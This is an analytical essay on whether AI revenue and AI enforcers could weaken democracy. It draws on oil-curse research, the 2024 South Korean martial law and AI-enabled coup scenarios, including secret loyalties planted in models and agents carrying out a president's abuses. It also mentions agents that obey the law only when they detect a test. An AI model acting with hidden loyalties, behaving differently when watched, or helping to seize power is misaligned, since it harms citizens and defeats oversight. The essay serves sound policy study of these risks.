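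Estimates of oil's effect on democracy depend heavily on the method of comparison. Suppose a kingdom scores 2 for democracy both before and after it finds oil, while a republic without oil scores 8 throughout. Comparing the two suggests that oil lowers the score by six points, while following the kingdom over time suggests that oil has no effect. But if the kingdom's neighbours without oil rose from 2 to 6 in the same decades, oil may have kept the kingdom from gaining four points. Haber and Menaldo allowed for this by also comparing oil and mineral producers with the trend in their region, and still found no general harm to democracy.

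Ross and Jørgen Juel Andersen replied in 2014, using Haber and Menaldo's own data. They split the period at the 1970s, when many governments nationalised their oil industries and began to collect profits that foreign companies had kept. Oil did little harm to democracy before the split, but from about 1980 it made dictatorships less likely to become democracies. This turning point fits the theory, which is about oil money reaching the government, although anyone who searches a long record for a turning point has a good chance of finding one.

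Even on Ross's reading, oil mainly helps existing dictatorships last. His 2012 book, *The Oil Curse*, found little sign that it brings down rich democracies. Norway was a democracy when it discovered its large North Sea fields in 1969, and it still is. Thad Dunning has argued that oil money can even protect democracy in very unequal countries, because the rich have less reason to fear that poor voters will tax them. Together, the studies give moderate support to the claim that a government with its own income can put off demands for democracy, but much less to the claim that an established democracy will stop holding meaningful elections once it gains such income.

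### From oil revenue to AI revenue

Norway already had parties, courts and a free press when it began receiving oil revenue. Countries that have these institutions today would receive AI revenue under similar conditions, so the evidence is most reassuring about the countries whose parliaments are at issue. But states usually own their oil, whereas AI profits would go to companies that can hire lobbyists or threaten to move. By Tilly's reasoning, a government that depended on taxes from a few AI companies would listen to those companies, which would limit its power without giving any of it to voters.

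The companies would need customers, so someone would have to give people without wages money to spend. If the government did, people would depend on income from a state that no longer needed their taxes. Kulveit and colleagues warn that this kind of economic fix would make people more dependent on the state's goodwill just as the state had less reason to show it.

The comparison fails altogether for officials and soldiers. Norway doesn't need much income tax to stay solvent, but Norwegians run its ministries and serve in its army. Even the oil monarchies of the Gulf need large numbers of people to carry guns. There is no example yet of how a government behaves when it needs neither people's money nor their obedience to orders.

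Some rulers have recruited enforcers with few ties to the population. Bahrain's Sunni monarchy has long hired Sunni foreigners into its security forces, although most Bahrainis are Shia. When mass protests threatened the monarchy in 2011, it also brought in troops and police from Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, and crushed the protests.

### Orders that soldiers didn't carry out

Late on 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law, banned political activity and sent soldiers to the National Assembly. Under the constitution, a president must lift martial law if a majority of the Assembly's members demand it. Members climbed over fences to get in. Soon after one in the morning, the 190 of 300 members who had made it inside voted unanimously to end martial law.

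Special forces were already in the building. Their commander, Kwak Jong-keun, later testified that Yoon had told him to break down the door and drag the members out. He didn't do it. When the Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office in April 2025, it said the Assembly could vote so quickly because citizens had resisted and soldiers and police had carried out their orders half-heartedly.

South Korea's constitution gave legal force to the National Assembly's vote to end martial law, but members were able to vote only because the soldiers and police acted slowly. Machines that did what President Yoon wanted could have cleared the chamber in minutes. The Assembly would still have had the right to end martial law, but it would have been unable to use it.

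Officials can do the same by staying at their desks and ignoring orders. In March 1920, rebel troops took Berlin and put Wolfgang Kapp in the chancellor's office. Senior civil servants wouldn't work for him, the central bank refused him money, and a general strike shut down the city. He gave up after four days.

Refusal often fails, though. In May 1989 General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing. The authorities imprisoned him and used other commanders to clear the city. Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan studied 323 campaigns against governments and occupiers between 1900 and 2006, and found that non-violent campaigns succeeded far more often when members of the security forces changed sides. But this comparison exaggerates the effect of changing sides if soldiers desert governments that are already losing.

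People also refuse orders that they ought to obey. In March 1914, dozens of British cavalry officers at the Curragh camp in Ireland said that they would rather lose their posts than act against Ulster's opponents of Irish self-government. The House of Commons had already passed the self-government bill twice. The officers' refusal weakened an elected parliament, and a machine would not have had their loyalties. The record therefore shows only that seizing power has usually required the cooperation of many people, some of whom may refuse, and not that disobedience is good for democracy in general.

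The number of people needed to carry out an unlawful plan matters more than the courage of any one of them. Suppose a plan needs 50 people, and each has a 5 percent chance of refusing or telling a journalist. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or 92 percent. If AI systems do most of the work and the plan needs only five people, the chance falls to 23 percent.

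### How a few people could rule within the law

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes three ways AI could help a small group take power. A head of government could replace officials and soldiers with AI systems openly loyal to that leader. Someone with access to a system's training could give it a secret loyalty, so that it serves the government until the coup begins. Or a few people could have sole use of AI systems that plan strategy, break into computers and design weapons far better than anyone else can. Davidson and colleagues point out that coups have succeeded with a few battalions, so the group wouldn't have to automate a whole army.

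The first route may require no visible coup. *The Unitary Artificial Executive* (Rozenshtein 2025), a lecture by a law professor who once worked at the US Justice Department, argues that the main limit on a president's control is practical. Nearly three million employees make more decisions than any president can track, and they can delay, misread or quietly resist instructions. Rozenshtein expects AI to remove this limit. A model trained on a president's speeches, orders and social media posts could check every memo for agreement with the president's views. It could even supply a view on matters the president had never thought about, such as wetlands permits.

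The US government has taken small steps in this direction. According to Rozenshtein, in early 2025 the Department of Government Efficiency, which was cutting the federal workforce, used a language model to sort employees' replies to an email offering them a way to resign. It then used AI to judge from employees' descriptions of their week's work whether that work was essential. He notes that a government could use the same method to look for dissent.

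Suppose a president wins a fair election and fills vacant posts with AI agents that follow the president's policies. Congress funds the agents because they save money. Other agents write a legal opinion to support each order. Tax agents audit an opposition television station and find real mistakes, as they would at most companies. Election agents reject several opposition candidates over errors in their paperwork. A court orders the election agency to restore the candidates, and the agency rejects them again that afternoon over a different error. Congress still sits, the election takes place on time, and nearly every document would look defensible to a lawyer who read it on its own.

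In today's government, each step of an abuse would pass through people who could see the pattern. Lawfare's *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law*, an article by a group of legal scholars, lists what would change if AI agents did the work instead. American officials can refuse to break the law without losing their jobs, and they may fear prosecution under the next president, but neither would be true of AI agents. The agents would be built to keep secrets, so fewer abuses would leak, and they could finish an action before a court had time to stop it. Outsiders might also be unable to tell that a government's AI agent was behind a harmful act online.

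Secret loyalties would be even harder to deal with. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, points out that the only US agencies able to check models for them belong to the executive branch. That branch also has great influence over the companies that build the models, so it would have both the means and a reason to plant a secret loyalty itself.

The counterargument is that voters elect the president but not the government's three million employees. If agents carried out the president's policies faithfully, elections might change more than they do now. Lawfare accepts that this could be a benefit, and some of its writers want a large role for AI in government. Rozenshtein thinks the slowness and independence of officials may be what protects the country from tyranny. The example of the Curragh officers suggests that he is too generous to disobedience. A better arrangement would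 keep enforcers obedient to lawful orders and stop them from carrying out unlawful ones, but human institutions have never managed this reliably.

### Enforcers that obey the law

AI might do a better job of keeping governments within the law. In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues propose that developers train agents to be loyal to the people they work for only within the law. An agent working for a government would refuse to break important constitutional and criminal laws, whoever gave the order. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan argue in *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (2025) that before a government gives agents any of its power, it should verify that they would refuse, including by ordering them to break the law as a test.

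The proposal would turn a weakness of automated government, the uniformity of its AI systems, into a strength. A ruler whose general resists an order can look for another general, as the Chinese leadership did in 1989. Copies of one model are likely to respond to the same order in much the same way, so if one refused, the rest probably would too. If the training failed, that uniformity would be dangerous, because all the copies would obey.

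In the constitution for Claude that it published in January 2026, Anthropic notes that people who seized power illegitimately have needed many others to help them. It asks Claude to see itself as one of those "many hands" and refuse to help, as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters. Claude is to refuse even if the request comes from Anthropic, and helping anyone seize extreme and illegitimate control over society is among the few things it must never do, whatever its instructions.

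This goes further than obeying the law. The constitution asks Claude to consider whether someone is gaining power by a fair process, whether courts, elections or the press can still check that power, and whether the person is acting openly. It also notes that laws may fail to prevent harmful concentrations of power, or may change to allow them. In the imaginary presidency above, a model that looked only for broken laws might have approved each audit, but considering these questions might have helped it notice that only the opposition was being audited.

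The document has limits that matter for governments. It covers Anthropic's general models, but the company says it also has specialised models that don't fully fit the document. Claude may refuse to help, but it may not resist when Anthropic legitimately retrains it or shuts it down. That is a sensible precaution against a model with bad judgment, but it means the refusal lasts only as long as the company is willing to keep it. Lawfare's reasons for concern include attempts by the US government to force AI companies to remove safeguards against government misuse.

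Nobody can be sure that the training works, either. Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, accepts that the law could give agents duties without making them legal persons, and points to Spanish entities that already have a comparable status. But she doubts the technology, because an agent might follow the law when it detects a test and break it when nobody is checking.

An AI agent that always obeys the law still needs someone to decide what the law is, which Rozenshtein counts among the unsolved problems. Suppose a president orders agents to keep members out of the legislature, citing government lawyers' opinion that a national emergency permits it. If the agents accept the government's reading of the law, the president only needs to appoint agreeable lawyers to make them obey. If they rely on their own reading, the company that trained them has in effect decided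 a constitutional question that belongs to the courts. If they wait for a judge, they may act too late in a real emergency.

A workable rule might depend on how much harm a mistake could do. While the law is in doubt, AI agents could carry out orders that a court can reverse later, such as withholding a grant, and decline orders that it can't reverse or that would stop a court or parliament from meeting. They would obey a final court ruling against the government. This rule would still leave the problem of judges appointed by the president, and it would sometimes prevent a government from doing something urgent and lawful. But the agents wouldn't have to settle the hardest questions of constitutional law on their own.

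### How quickly governments change

All this may be far off. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will transform society over decades, as electricity did. Inventing a capability takes less time than building useful products, and organisations take longer still to change how they work. Factory owners got little from electric motors until they redesigned their plants around them. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the longest delays where errors are dangerous, and expect many jobs to consist of specifying what AI systems should do and supervising them.

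*AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) describes a trial in which a model flagged firms as fraudulent and inspectors confirmed that the firms didn't exist. But the tax department often acted late or inconsistently because it had no clear procedure for following up the model's warnings.

The US federal government listed 3,611 uses of AI on 13 April 2026, of which 1,818 were in use or in trials, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump promised to drain the swamp. AI is making it unfireable*. The list had more than tripled since 2023, when it had a little over 1,000 entries. But an entry can be anything from a translation tool to a system that helps to choose whom to investigate, and the count doesn't show how many decisions people have stopped making. Bullock and colleagues found that most of the systems listed in 2023 processed data or advised officials,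 and none did varied and complex work on its own. Lawfare wrote shortly before July 2026 that advanced AI had still not fundamentally changed how the executive branch works.

So far, Narayanan and Kapoor are right about government offices, but the list is growing, which is a reason not to count on having decades. Their argument applies best to the gradual danger, in which AI has to replace most of the people a state relies on. It applies less well to the danger from a small group, which would need only a few loyal units and a few key offices.

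Human supervision of AI enforcement isn't enough to make a government heed its citizens, because it also matters how many supervisors there are and who chooses them. If 50 officers each command a thousand armed drones, humans still control the drones, but a president who wants to use them against the legislature has to persuade only 50 officers instead of 50,000 soldiers, and can choose those officers carefully.

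### Too much state and too little

Bullock and colleagues explain why keeping AI out of government altogether, though simplest, could also lead people to lose their freedom. They draw on the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, who hold that liberty survives only in a narrow corridor between a state strong enough to crush society and one too weak to keep order, protect rights or provide services. Countries stay in the corridor only while the state and society grow stronger together.

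New technology can make a state too strong for its citizens to control or too weak to enforce its laws. Bullock and colleagues cite research by the political scientist Sam van Noort, who argues that factory work made mass protest more likely and more expensive to suppress, which helped bring democracy. AI that monitored every camera and payment could reverse that. But if companies, criminals and ordinary people adopted AI faster than the state did, they could hide money in structures that no human inspector could untangle, or flood offices with more activity than officials could examine. If the tax office couldn't find taxpayers, the tax laws parliament passed would have no effect.

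Dividing power among many agencies and companies isn't enough to protect against an overpowering state unless somebody can be made to answer for each part. In *From Democracies to Autocracies*, Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026) compared six AI systems used for surveillance, policing or war in the United States, Britain, the Netherlands, Israel, China and Russia. They had expected the features that help authoritarian practices to differ greatly between democracies and autocracies, but both had features such as merged government databases, weak rules against misuse and human checks that users ignored. Centralised systems often escaped formal oversight because security agencies ran them, while fragmented ones escaped it because everyone involved could say somebody else was responsible. Six well-documented systems can't show how common any of this is.

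Automation need not proceed at the same pace on both sides of the corridor. A state becomes too weak mostly through failures in everyday work, such as collecting taxes, catching fraud and answering letters, where slow officials cause problems and a court can usually correct mistakes. It becomes too powerful mostly through armed force, surveillance, and control of elections and communications. A country could therefore automate its fraud investigations quickly while still making its leader rely on large numbers of people, under several separate commands, to use its weapons. It would have to pay soldiers it might not need for fighting so that they could refuse unlawful orders, though in most years there would be none.
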